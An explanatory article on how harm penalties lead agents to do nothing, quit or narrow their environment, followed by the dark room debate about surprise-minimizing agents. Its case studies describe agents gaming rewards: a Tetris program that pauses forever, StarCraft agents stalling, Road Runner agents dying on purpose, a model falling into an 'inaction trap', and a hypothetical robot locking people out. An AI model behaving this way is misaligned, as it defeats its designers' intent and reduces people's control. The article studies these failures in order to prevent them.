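# Why harm-minimizing agents may prefer doing nothing and how to prevent it

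## Why penalties alone favour doing nothing

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a program learns what to do from numerical scores. Designers give positive scores for results they want and negative scores, or penalties, for results they want to avoid. Penalties matter in AI safety because much of what people ask of a powerful system is that it not do certain things, such as injure anyone, break things, or change the world more than its job requires. An agent given only instructions like these can often satisfy them most easily by doing nothing. It may also score well by leaving the situation, or by making its surroundings so empty that little can go wrong. Neuroscientists and philosophers call a version of this the dark room problem: if brains work to minimize surprise, why don't animals find a dark, quiet room and stay there?

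An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and picks actions, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model that operates a computer. At each time step, the agent takes one action and receives a reward, a number that can be positive, negative or zero. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state the agent might reach. An episode is one complete run, from a starting state to an ending such as a goal, a defeat or a time limit. In the simplest case, the score for an episode is the sum of its rewards, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected score. *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, formalizes this setup as a Markov decision process. A no-op, short for "no operation", is the action of doing nothing for one time step.

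### The basic argument

Suppose that an action a earns a task reward R(a) and causes some amount of a bad thing, P(a). The designer picks a penalty weight, λ, which sets how much a unit of the bad thing counts against a unit of task reward. The agent's score for the action is then

J(a) = R(a) − λP(a).

Suppose also that P(a) is never negative, and that the no-op receives no reward and incurs no penalty. The no-op then scores 0, and another action beats it only if R(a) is greater than λP(a). Without the task reward, every action scores −λP(a), which is at most zero, so no action can beat the no-op. Harmless actions can tie with it, so the agent doesn't have to choose the no-op, but it never has a reason to choose anything else.

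The same holds for whole episodes, as long as the no-op has zero penalty in every state the agent passes through while idle. A policy that always chooses the no-op then scores 0, and without a task reward every other policy scores 0 or less. A more capable agent may find actions with smaller penalties, but it still cannot score higher than it would by doing nothing.

### Standing still

Suppose a robot earns 5 for tidying a table but has a one-in-ten chance of breaking a vase worth 10. The expected damage is 1, so tidying scores 5 − λ, where λ is the weight on expected damage, and doing nothing scores 0. If λ is 2, tidying scores 3 and the robot tidies. If λ is 5, tidying scores 0, the same as doing nothing. If λ is 6, tidying scores −1 and the robot does nothing. An objective creates an inaction incentive when, as in this last case, doing nothing scores higher than every useful action.

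A designer who raises λ usually wants the robot to work more carefully, not to stop working. The robot can do this only if it has a less damaging action available. If it also has a slower method that earns only 4 but does expected damage of 0.2, it will switch to that method once λ passes 1.25 and keep tidying until λ passes 20. In general, the agent stops when λ exceeds the largest ratio of reward to expected damage among its actions. If some useful action does no damage, no value of λ will make the agent stop.

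### Withdrawal

Now suppose that each step subtracts 1 from the agent's score, and that a goal worth 10 is 20 steps away. Finishing the job scores 10 − 20 = −10, while ending the episode at once scores 0, so the agent's best action is to quit. Without a time limit, standing still would be worse than either, because the penalties would continue forever. To make finishing better than quitting, the designer would have to put the goal fewer than 10 steps away or make it worth more than 20.

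Designers still have a good reason to penalize steps. If the only reward comes at the goal, an agent may wander for a very long time before it learns anything. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) describes an earlier result showing that, for one kind of learner, the time needed to learn good behaviour can grow exponentially with the number of states when only the goal is rewarded. With a penalty on every step, that time grows no faster than the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

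The best policy depends heavily on the size of the penalty for each step. The worked example in *Making Complex Decisions* is a grid of four squares by three with two exits, one worth +1 and the other −1. Each move goes the intended way 80% of the time and slips sideways otherwise. With a penalty of 0.04 a step, the best policy takes the long way round to the good exit to avoid slipping into the bad one. With a penalty of 1.6284 or more, the best policy is to head for the nearest exit, even if it is the one worth −1. With a penalty below 0.0221, the agent takes no risks, and on the two squares beside the bad exit it repeatedly walks into a wall until a harmless slip moves it on. If each step earns a reward instead of a penalty, the agent avoids both exits for ever.

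The same effect appears in imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert. In one common design, the reward for each step is log D, where D is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the step looks more like the expert's. This logarithm is always negative, so each step lowers the total reward and shorter episodes tend to score higher. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call this termination bias in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. They tested it in small grid worlds, including one with four doors where opening any door ended the episode but only the red door counted as success. In worlds where episodes could end without success, agents trained with this reward settled on poor policies.

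When reaching the goal was the only way to end an episode, the bias towards ending early looked like skill. Jena and colleagues fixed D at 0.5, which removed all information about the expert and left a constant penalty per step, and agents in the simpler worlds still learned to finish. A good score in a world with one exit is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned the task. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, distinguishes this bias from learning with a pair of three-state worlds. The reward for each step is +1 in one world and −1 in the other, so an algorithm that always ends early does well in the −1 world and badly in the +1 world.

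The opposite bias can arise when every step that matches the expert earns a positive reward, because an agent may put off finishing to collect more. Jena and colleagues worked this out for an idealized case with discounting, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. Looping just short of the goal yields at least as much reward as reaching it whenever γ is about 0.618 or more, and most practical systems set γ close to 1. They proposed a reward that can be positive or negative, log D − log(1 − D), which discourages both looping and early exits.

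### Environment-narrowing

A third way to keep the penalty low is to change the surroundings. Suppose a kitchen robot receives a penalty of 1 for every step that a cat spends on the counter, and the cat will be there for the next 10 steps. If the robot does nothing, its total penalty is 10. If it shuts the cat out, it receives a single penalty of 3, which is 7 less. Shutting the cat out lowers the total whenever the cat would otherwise stay for more than three steps, and over 1,000 steps it would lower the total by 997.

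In this example, the penalty counts events that the robot did not cause, so the robot can be penalized for doing nothing and has a reason to intervene. Sometimes it intervenes as the designer hoped, for example by screwing down a loose shelf. But the same penalty gives it a reason to lock the kitchen door if a person keeps dropping plates and that is the easiest way to stop them. Environment-narrowing is arguably the most worrying of the three responses in a capable agent, because an agent that plans further ahead gains more from it and an agent with more available actions can do it more easily.

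### When acting wins

The basic argument fails if the no-op is also penalized or if some action brings enough reward to offset its penalty, and designers have tried both.

*Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (2025) describes a simulated tennis player that played long, passive rallies when its early rewards neither penalized stalling nor encouraged attacking. The redesign added a small penalty per step, a reward for winning points and bonuses for attacking play at the same time, so the effect of the step penalty alone is unknown. Penalizing each step is also risky in any environment with a quick exit, because it gives the agent a reason to leave instead of standing still.

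Li and Shi (2026) provide better evidence on the value of a task reward in *RLVP*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In one condition, the model lost points for every faulty step and gained nothing for finishing. Its success rate fell to about zero in all three training runs because the surest way to avoid errors was to attempt nothing, a problem Li and Shi call the inaction trap.

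Combining a penalty with a task reward worked much better in their test on command-line tasks, where a smaller model lost points for destructive commands such as deleting whole directories. Compared with training on the task reward alone, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode and productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13, so the model had not become safer by doing less. However, both versions solved only around a tenth of the tasks, so it's unclear how much the penalty would hinder a model that was good at them.

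The availability of rewards may not be enough to make an agent act, because an agent that learns by trial and error responds to rewards it has collected, and a penalty can stop it before it collects any. In *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), a simulated attacker had to work its way through an undefended computer network. With a penalty of 1 for each invalid action, it kept to actions that were certain to be valid, even when they earned nothing, and its total reward was 0. When the simulator instead silently replaced invalid actions with random valid ones, without a penalty, the total was 283. When it also scored those replaced actions at 0, the total was 359. Better policies were therefore available in that network, but the penalized agent did not learn them.

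Changing the relative size of rewards and penalties can cause a similar problem. In the Atari game Pitfall, penalties are common and can be as small as 1 point, while treasures are rare and worth 2,000 to 5,000. Programmers often clip game rewards to the range from −1 to 1 to keep training stable. A route that takes ten 1-point penalties to reach a 2,000-point treasure is worth 1,990 before clipping and −9 after. *Go-Explore* (2019), which introduced a method for games with rare rewards, reports that clipping makes learning nearly impossible in Pitfall. The method instead multiplies rewards by 0.001, which keeps their proportions.

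Li and Shi explain how penalties can favour doing nothing even when the agent is also rewarded for completing the task. Their training method runs several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all of them receive the same task reward, so the agent learns nothing from it. Only the penalty then differs between attempts, and training reinforces those that did the least. In a simulated airline help desk, general rules such as "confirm before calling" led the agent to stop making the risky calls within a handful of training rounds. Rules that were part of doing the job, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not have this effect.

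### Programs that paused or refused to lose

The paper *StarCraft II* (2017) introduced the strategy game of that name as a test for reinforcement learning. Its agents played against the easiest built-in opponent and received 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, with a tie declared after 30 minutes. None learned to win a single game. The most successful one avoided constant losses by using its faction's ability to lift buildings off the ground and move them out of the enemy's range, which made it hard for the opponent to finish the game in time. For an agent that does not win, this scoring amounts to only a penalty for losing, even though it includes a reward for winning.

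*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes an older and better-known case, a program that plays Nintendo games without knowing their rules. The program takes a short recording of a human player, finds values in the console's memory that tend to go up, and searches for button presses that raise them further. Murphy had pressed the start button in his recordings, so pausing was among the program's possible moves. In Tetris, it stacked the blocks badly and completed no lines. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed.

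Murphy's program had no explicit penalty for losing, so it fits the basic argument only loosely. But it made a similar comparison, rating every way of continuing as bad and pausing as roughly neutral. Murphy suspected that a pause even registered as slight progress, because counters such as the position in the music kept advancing. The program did not always stay paused. On its last life in Bubble Bobble, it paused for about a thousand frames until its search found a good sequence of moves, then resumed and killed three monsters.

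Some agents lose on purpose to gain reward rather than to avoid a loss. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes agents in the game Road Runner that deliberately die at a precise moment in the first level, because repeating part of it earns more points than playing the harder second level. Fixing this would require changing what earns points, and adding a task reward would not help.

### What the penalty measures

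How strongly a penalty favours doing nothing depends on whether it measures impact, harm or surprise. Impact is how much an agent changes the world compared with some baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares several baselines, including what would have happened had the agent done nothing. Under that baseline, doing nothing has zero impact by definition. Harm is how much worse off someone is, and whether standing by counts as harm depends on the comparison the designer chooses. Surprise, or surprisal, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to what the agent observed, regardless of who caused it. An agent standing still on a busy street can therefore be penalized for surprise at every step, and may do better by walking somewhere more predictable.

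## The dark room problem and the answer from prior expectations

Whether an agent that minimizes surprise would stay in a dark room depends on what it expects to observe. Much of the debate is therefore about where those expectations come from and whether they are really desires.

Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its errors. *The Problems with Prediction* (Sims, 2017) describes a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the level below. When a prediction fails, the mismatch, called prediction error, passes back up to the higher level, which revises its prediction. A person who hears a clang from behind a door marked "kitchen" hears pots and pans, because the higher levels already predict them. Action also reduces prediction error, by changing the input to fit the prediction. The brain predicts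 how a raised arm would feel, and reflexes move the arm until the feeling matches.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle extends this idea from brains to all living things. An organism can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, as a fish survives only in water. If the organism's model gives those conditions a high probability, avoiding improbable sensations will tend to keep it alive.

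### Surprisal and free energy

A generative model is an agent's probability model of what causes its observations, including what it expects to observe. Write m for the model and s for a sensory observation. In these symbols, the surprisal of s is

−ln p(s | m),

in units called nats. An observation that the model treats as certain has a surprisal of 0. One with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.61.

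An agent usually cannot calculate this directly. As *Inference of Affordances and Active Motor Control in Simulated Agents* (2022) explains, it would have to add up the contributions of every state of the world that could have led to the observation. Free energy is a substitute that it can calculate. If q(x) is the agent's current belief about the hidden cause x, the free energy is

F = E_q[ln q(x) − ln p(s, x | m)] = −ln p(s | m) + KL[q(x) ‖ p(x | s, m)].

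The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's belief is from the one Bayes' rule would give. It is never negative, so free energy is never smaller than surprisal.

Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that someone is cooking or mending a bicycle, and then hears a clang. Cooking produces such a clang with probability 0.8 and mending with probability 0.2, so the clang had an overall probability of 0.5 and its surprisal is 0.69. If the agent still thinks the two causes equally likely, its free energy is 0.92. If it updates to 0.8 for cooking, its free energy falls to 0.69. To lower it further, the agent has to change its model or get different observations, which it could do by entering a dark room.

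### Thornton's dilemma

*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the puzzle as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton grants that adaptation can look like a reduction of surprise. But he objects that the amount of surprise depends on how the agent interprets what it observes, and that the theory doesn't explain where this interpretation comes from.

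In his example, a spectator arrives at a football match and finds the players running round the edge of the pitch. The spectator can reduce the surprise by deciding that this is an athletics meeting. But the running was surprising only because the spectator had expected football, so it would be circular to explain that first interpretation by surprise reduction.

If agents instead don't interpret raw sensory data and only track how often each kind occurs, the best way for them to reduce surprise is to block out their senses, or to go to the least stimulating place available and stay there. Thornton's dilemma is therefore that the theory is true by definition if models are unrestricted, while without such models it has content but predicts very stupid behaviour.

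### Surprise relative to a model

Friston replies that the puzzle confuses two quantities. The entropy H(s) measures how variable the sensory input is, and a dark room minimizes it. The average surprise H(s | m) also depends on the model that predicts the input. It equals the entropy plus the divergence between how often each observation occurs and how often the model predicts it. A dark room makes the entropy zero but can make the divergence very large.

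An agent that expects light with probability 0.9 and darkness with probability 0.1 has a surprise of −ln 0.1 = 2.30 nats for each step in a dark room and −ln 0.9 = 0.11 nats for each step in a lit room. Leaving the dark room reduces its surprise by about 2.20 nats per step, so even if the exit adds 10 nats, the reduction offsets that within five steps. An agent that expects darkness with probability 0.9 has the opposite values, so it stays. Friston points out that such agents exist, since some animals have evolved to live in caves.

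This answers the puzzle as Thornton posed it, but the first agent, which flees the dark room, would still settle in a bright, empty one. Although it expects light 90% of the time, its average surprise is only 0.11 nats a step in a room that is always lit, compared with 0.33 in a room that is lit 90% of the time. Friston's fuller answer is that animals in a changing world have models that predict movement through many different states, which makes staying put improbable. This answer requires the model to include an expectation of variety.

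The expectations also have to last. Suppose the agent learns by counting lit and dark steps, and starts as if it had seen nine lit steps and one dark one. After 8 steps in the dark, it expects light and darkness equally. After 80, it expects darkness with probability 0.9 and has no reason to leave. An agent that learns freely from its surroundings can get used to the dark room unless something keeps its original expectations fixed. Friston proposes that evolution does this, and treats evolution as the same minimization of surprise over a much longer time.

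### Four robots at a football match

Thornton answered with four imaginary camera robots that film football. All of them minimize surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently, so they respond differently to a pink blob in the corner of the picture. MIN1 reasons about light and solid objects, finds pink somewhat unlikely, and crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges. MIN2 uses the statistics of the image, finds blobs normal, and does nothing. MIN3 expects texture, so it wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. MIN4 uses knowledge of football and the real world, identifies the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

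Clark and Friston reply that the choice of model is constrained. If robots compete to survive, or a designer picks among them, only those with a suitable measure of surprise will remain. Friston adds that for any given environment, one model has the lowest average free energy. Clark then asks who fixes the environment and the period over which to average. Many species share a woodland, and he doubts that the theory could be used to identify one of them as optimal.

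Selection probably explains why animals have useful models. This explanation is less useful to someone building a robot, because a designer who keeps the robots that film well is applying a standard from outside the surprise objective. A designer who selected only for low surprise might well end up with MIN2.

Clark also asks whether "reduce surprise, live longer" is a tautology. Friston accepts that it is for surprise itself: "agents that frequent unsurprising states are in those states frequently." He thinks the free-energy bound adds substance because it explains why organisms must infer the causes of their sensations. That may explain why animals perceive, but it doesn't answer the question the dark room raises, which is what states they will seek.

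### Three problems under one name

Sims argues that the dark room problem combines several problems. The negative problem is why a surprise minimizer would not avoid all stimulation. The positive problem is how such an agent could play, explore or exploit a lucky find. The triviality problem is whether the theory still has any empirical content once its defenders have answered the other two. Friston's appeal to the agent's model addresses the negative problem but makes the positive one harder, because the model now has to supply everything that desires used to.

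Gershman and Daw, whom Sims quotes, illustrate the difficulty by asking whether the first amphibian to leave the water should dive back in, and whether someone who has been poor all their life should turn down a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be improbable. Sims suggests that a deeper expectation of having food and resources can outweigh the shallower expectation of staying poor. This is plausible enough, but it means that the deep expectations function as preferences.

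The origin of these prior expectations also needs explaining. An animal can learn from its environment that two solid objects never occupy the same place, but if only one species prefers caves, that preference must be innate. If the brain merely represents the preference, Sims asks, why doesn't the preference change when the evidence goes against it? If the preference is instead a fixed feature of the body, such as metabolism, one has to explain how the body affects the brain's calculations. He thinks the free-energy principle can explain this by treating bodies and genes as surprise minimizers too, but that this makes the triviality problem worse.

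### Hunger that an agent can predict

The philosopher Colin Klein objects to the obvious reply that anyone in a dark room would get hungry and leave, because hunger is easy to predict. Lying with his eyes shut, he could predict that "I will get more and more hungry, and then die." *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) uses his example to argue that a surprise minimizer should avoid hunger only if hunger increases its prediction error, which steadily growing hunger may not do.

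Defenders answer that the body has its own expectations. On the account Sims describes, the brain predicts the internal signals of a well-fed body, and hunger is a departure from those signals. A person may consciously forecast starvation while a lower level of the system keeps predicting food. Klein's forecast would then not remove the prediction error from hunger.

A drawback of this reply is that it somewhat changes the meaning of "prediction". *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (2015), a blog post otherwise sympathetic to predictive accounts, concedes that these evolved expectations of food and warmth may not be predictions at all. It compares them to the way skin heals, a structural feature that fits an organism to its surroundings. Such a feature could certainly get an animal out of the room, but it would do so because evolution built the animal to seek food.

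### Predicting oneself

Friston has also answered that people find dark rooms surprising because they do not expect to be in them. Sun and Firestone accept that this solves the immediate problem, since an agent that predicts its own departure can reduce its error by leaving. But they worry that the same reasoning could also explain that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds.

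Sun and Firestone compare this with a dispute from the 1950s. The psychologist B. F. Skinner held that reinforcement, or reward, explains behaviour, and the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed to things people do that nobody rewards, such as talking to themselves. Skinner answered that people reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this is either false, because talking to oneself is often not rewarding, or trivially true, because one can say it about any behaviour. Sun and Firestone think the appeal to self-prediction is likewise either false, because people have no such predictions about lingering in rooms, or trivially true, because the theory can accommodate whatever they do.

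Prior expectations also raise a puzzle about action. A thirsty agent that predicts it will drink can remove the error by drinking or by dropping the prediction, and dropping the prediction is often easier. If no evidence could change the prediction "I drink water when I'm thirsty", the agent could not drop it, but people do forgo water when it is unsafe or when they are fasting. Adding an exception for each case would turn the prediction into a description of what people do, written after the fact, and it is hard to see how an innate prediction could include an exception for a religious fast.

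### Optimistic predictions

*Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) replied that useful predictions have to be optimistic. An animal in a famine keeps predicting adequate blood sugar, and this unwarranted confidence drives it to forage. Too much optimism leads to disappointment, so a successful agent has to keep its expectations close enough to what it can achieve.

The prior-expectations account uses precision, the confidence that the system assigns to a prediction or an error, to explain when an agent acts and when it changes its mind. A very precise prediction changes little in response to contrary evidence and works like a goal, while an imprecise one changes easily and works like a belief. Some bodily predictions are precise from birth, and others become precise through habit or the influence of parents and peers. In a hunger striker, a social or ideological expectation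 is temporarily more precise than the bodily one. A child who expects to be brilliant at mathematics and then does badly may lower the expectation, so that something like a goal becomes something like a belief.

This answers the puzzle about thirst better than a list of exceptions does, because it gives one quantity that could differ between the fasting person and the thirsty one. Van de Cruys and colleagues add that ordinary explanations can be circular too, such as saying that people give to charity because they want to be charitable. They also claim that their account is highly testable, because once researchers specify an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimizing long-term prediction error.

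That claim is only as strong as the specification of an animal's initial expectations and their precision. Researchers could test the theory if they measured both before watching what the animal does. But if they infer a hunger striker's precisions from the hunger strike, the theory will fit the behavior automatically. *Controlled Optimism* mentions experiments in which changing people's confidence in a painkiller changed their placebo response. Those experiments are a start, but nobody in the exchange describes a comparable measurement for leaving a room.

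### The Homeostatic Room

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, replied with a modified dark room, the Homeostatic Room, which has an intravenous drip that supplies the right nutrients, a thermostat, and whatever else the body needs. Every bodily expectation comes true there and nothing unexpected happens, so an agent that is optimistic only about its body should stay forever, though most people presumably would not.

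A defender of the theory can also make the agent optimistic about seeing friends and going for walks. Sun and Firestone accept that such an agent would leave the dark room, but they ask what makes these predictions optimistic. Being optimistic roughly means predicting what one wants. A feast is an optimistic prediction for one person and a day alone in meditation is one for an ascetic, because they want different things. They argue that evolution can't supply the standard either, since the ascetic is not following evolutionary drives. The theory was meant to replace beliefs and desires with prediction alone, but in their view it still relies on desires.

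They also point out that people often predict things they hope to prevent. Someone going out for the evening may expect to drink too much and therefore take less cash. If this person gives overdrinking a probability of 0.8, drinking too much has a surprisal of 0.22 nats and staying sober has a surprisal of 1.61. An agent that acted only to make its predictions come true would get drunk, because that yields 1.39 nats less surprisal. By the same logic, friends who had heard the prediction should help make it come true, and an investor who expects a crash should try to cause one.

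One could reply that the person really predicts something like "I will overdrink or find a way not to", or that they don't know their own predictions. Sun and Firestone see problems with both replies. It is hard to say which alternatives the first prediction should include, and the second reply assumes that people are extremely ignorant of themselves. Another suggestion is that agents accept surprise now in order to predict better later. Sun and Firestone object that people replay favourite songs even when they have nothing left to learn from them.

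### Later defences and restatements

Klein's short unpublished letter *Predictive Processing* (2020) raises a further worry, that prediction error may be too slow to guide urgent action. If higher levels of the brain receive only errors, someone who opens the front door to find an elephant must work out what it is by trial and correction. This takes many rounds if the error signal is a single bit, indicating only whether a guess was right. If the signal is rich enough to identify the elephant at once, the brain might as well have sent the picture. Friston had supported his case in 2012 with Conant and Ashby's theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, but Klein notes that Conant and Ashby's paper also calls error-controlled regulation "primitive and demonstrably inferior". Klein's objection is an argument against prediction error as the mechanism of urgent action,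 and leaves open whether free energy is a useful description of what animals achieve.

In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) use a simulated agent to offer a different diagnosis. They attribute the paradox mainly to the old assumption that agents should encode accurate models of the world. If the model is meant to guide action, it can be usefully wrong about the present, as when a hungry animal's model assigns high probability to being fed. This removes the paradox, but only because an inaccuracy in the right direction now serves as a goal.

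In *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, Fisher and Hohwy (2024) accept that on the free-energy account all inference is in a sense wishful. An agent that predicts it is drinking coffee keeps acting until the coffee arrives, though the prediction error will persist if there is no coffee to find. They add that the wish need not be for something good, so an agent can also "wish" for gloom and then seek evidence for it. That fits some cases of self-sabotage, but it makes it harder to explain why someone would take less cash to the bar to limit their drinking.

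The dark room objection is still debated. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) describe the dark room as the main thought experiment against a theory of mind without desires. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith restated the objection in a 2024 book, arguing that perception and action must involve more than reducing surprise. In a review of the 2022 textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, Lundh (2026) replies that the objection fails because surprise is always relative to a model, and human models favour light over darkness. But according to passages that Lundh quotes from the textbook, the model "cannot simply mimic external dynamics" and must specify the conditions that the organism prefers. Lundh doubts that it makes sense to call these preferences beliefs in bacteria, and concludes that the theory needs a much more detailed account of generative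 models.

### Preferences in the mathematics

Active inference, the version of the theory that researchers use to build agents, makes the role of preferences explicit. In this framework, as *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) explains, agents perceive by minimizing free energy and choose actions by minimizing expected free energy, a score for plans. One part of that score is called risk. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, define it for a plan π as

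KL[Q(x | π) ‖ P\*(x)],

where Q(x | π) is what the agent believes will happen under the plan and P\*(x) is a separate distribution over states that describes what it prefers.

Having two distributions solves the problem of pessimistic predictions. Suppose P\* gives overdrinking a probability of 0.1, and the person expects to overdrink with probability 0.8 when carrying plenty of cash and 0.3 when carrying little. The risks are then 1.36 and 0.15, so leaving the cash at home is the better plan. A pessimistic prediction no longer fulfils itself, because Q represents what the person expects and P\* represents what they aim for. But this is very close to the ordinary distinction between belief and desire, and Sun and Firestone could fairly say that P\* is the desire they were looking for.

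Torresan and colleagues largely agree. They write that specifying the preferences "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function", and that active inference agents generally cannot learn what they ought to do, so someone has to specify it in advance. They also cite a formal result that uses preferences of the form P\*(x) ∝ exp(R(x)), where R(x) is the reward for a state, so −ln P\*(x) is a constant minus the reward. When outcomes are certain, an agent that gives light a probability of 0.9 and darkness 0.1 behaves like one that earns 2.20 more reward for each step in the light than for each step in the dark. In an artificial agent, the answer from prior expectations is therefore much the same as adding a task reward to a penalty.

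The exact form of the preferences also affects how well agents learn to reach a goal. Torresan and colleagues simulated agents that had to cross a three-by-three grid in four moves. Of the 256 possible sequences of moves, 6 reached the goal. Agents whose preferences put nearly all the probability on a particular square at each step succeeded every time from the eighth attempt on. Agents that preferred only the final square, or squares near it, learned more slowly. Their success rate dropped sharply around the fiftieth attempt, then recovered to at least 60% in most later attempts.

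The agents without intermediate goals sometimes rated failing routes above successful ones, because they had rarely tried the failing routes and did not know where they led. Suppose P\* gives the goal 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A route that is certain to reach the goal on the fourth move has a risk of 4.61 on each of the three squares along the way and 0.08 at the end, or 13.9 in total. If the agent thinks a route is equally likely to lead to any of the nine squares at every step, the risk is 1.91 a step, or 7.6 in total. The uncertain route therefore gets a better rating because its total risk is lower. Other terms in the calculation partly corrected for this, as did a rule that chose each move by adding up the support for it across all routes. Giving agents a preference for the right square at each step removed the problem, but the designers then had to specify the whole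 route, and those agents learned less about the rest of the grid.

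## Information seeking as a reason to leave the dark room

An agent that expects light will leave a dark room because the darkness surprises it. A second answer to the dark room problem also applies to agents that don't expect light. An agent that plans ahead may accept some surprise now to learn things that will reduce its surprise later.

### Surprise as an investment

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curious Inferences*, a short reply to Sun and Firestone, that an agent that minimizes surprise in the long run has to explore. Its actions help determine what it will observe, so it can keep its prediction error low over a long period only if it learns how the world responds to what it does. Leaving the dark room raises its error for a while, but better predictions can later offset this increase.

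Suppose exploring adds 10 nats of surprise but makes every later step outside 0.5 nats less surprising. After 20 steps outside, the reduction offsets the initial increase. But this assumes the agent will have to deal with the outside world. If it is certain of darkness and the room stays dark, its surprise is zero at every step, and knowledge cannot lower it further. The argument for exploring therefore works for an animal whose food will run out, but is much weaker for an agent in the Homeostatic Room, which supplies everything the body needs.

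Seth and colleagues also give a stronger version of this argument, in which the agent values information directly. This version relies on expected free energy, the score that active inference agents use to compare plans.

### The two parts of expected free energy

Write s for an observation, x for the hidden state of the world that caused it, and P\*(s) for the probability that the agent's preferences give to s. The expected free energy of a plan π at one future step is

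G(π) = −E[ln P\*(s)] − E[KL[Q(x | s, π) ‖ Q(x | π)]],

where E is an average over what the agent expects to happen under the plan. The agent favours plans with low scores, and adds up the scores of the steps if a plan has several.

The quantity E[ln P\*(s)] measures how well the plan satisfies the agent's preferences, and is highest when the plan leads to observations that P\* makes probable. The other quantity is the expected information gain. Q(x | π) is the agent's belief about the hidden state before the observation, and Q(x | s, π) is its belief afterwards. The divergence between them is large when the observation would change the agent's belief a lot, and zero when it would not change it. Both quantities have a minus sign, so more of either improves the plan's score. The risk term from the previous section comes from splitting the same score differently, into risk and a penalty for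 ambiguous observations.

*Sophisticated Inference* (2020) notes that without the preferences, only the information gain remains. *Active inference* (2019), which compares the framework with reinforcement learning, similarly says that these agents stay curious even when no outcome is rewarding.

### A dark room and a sign

Suppose an agent is in a dark room with a corridor outside. Food is to the left or right of the corridor, and the agent thinks both equally likely. A reliable sign in the corridor points to the food. Reading it will raise one of the two probabilities from 0.5 to 1, so the information gain is ln(1/0.5) = ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whichever way the sign points. Staying in the room gives the agent no information, because it is already certain that it will observe darkness.

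The table compares the room with the corridor for an agent that looks one step ahead. The agent has preferences over three observations: darkness, a sign pointing left and a sign pointing right.

| P\* for darkness | P\* for each sign | Score of the room | Score of the corridor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 − 0.69 = 0.41 | Corridor |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.39 − 0.69 = 0.69 | Tie |
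| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 2.30 − 0.69 = 1.61 | Room |

The agent leaves if P\* makes darkness less than twice as probable as each sign. Curiosity can overcome a mild preference for the dark room, but a strong preference keeps the agent inside. If the sign is right only 90% of the time, the information gain falls to 0.37 nats, which gives the agent less reason to leave.

The agent also runs out of things to learn. With a preference of 0.4 for darkness and 0.3 for each sign, it scores the room at 0.92 and the corridor at 0.51. Lower scores are better, so it goes to read the sign. Once it knows where the food is, the corridor offers no new information and its score rises to 1.20, so the agent prefers the room again. In a world that doesn't change, curiosity explains why an agent would visit the corridor, but something else has to keep it from returning to the room.

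Food could do that, and it also gives the agent an ordinary reason to read the sign. Suppose finding food is 4 nats better than finding an empty spot. An agent that waits in the room for a step and then picks a side at random finds food half the time, so on average it does 2 nats worse than an agent that always finds food. If the agent can plan to act on what it reads, it should accept up to 2 nats of discomfort in the corridor to see the sign first. Any agent that maximizes expected reward would do the same without a separate term for information gain. That term matters when nothing the agent wants depends on what it learns.

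### Whether curiosity follows from minimizing surprise

Seth and colleagues write that the information-seeking terms "arise naturally out of the mathematical formalism". If so, a theory that starts from surprise alone would predict curiosity. But Seth's three co-authors, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, reached a different conclusion in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), which the letter cites. They examined where the information-seeking term comes from and found that minimizing free energy into the future does not require an agent to explore.

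*Generalised free energy and active inference* (Parr and Friston, 2019) gives the usual derivation, which is a proof by contradiction. Agents act on their beliefs about what they will do. If an agent that minimizes free energy did not believe it would choose plans with low expected free energy, it would choose other plans, and so would not be minimizing free energy. Millidge and colleagues object that this argument needs a definition of the free energy of a future event, and that expected free energy is only one candidate.

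The most direct candidate keeps the ordinary formula and averages it over the observations that might occur. Millidge and colleagues call it the free energy of the future. With P\*(s, x) for the agent's model of the future it prefers, the two candidates are

F_future(π) = E[ln Q(x | s) − ln P\*(s, x)]

G(π) = E[ln Q(x | π) − ln P\*(s, x)].

F_future uses the agent's belief after the observation, and G uses its belief before the observation, so G equals F_future minus the information gain. When Millidge and colleagues split F_future into its parts, the information gain appears with a plus sign, as a penalty. Ordinary free energy contains the same penalty, which stops an agent from changing its beliefs more than the evidence warrants. In a plan, the penalty discourages the agent from going anywhere that would change its beliefs.

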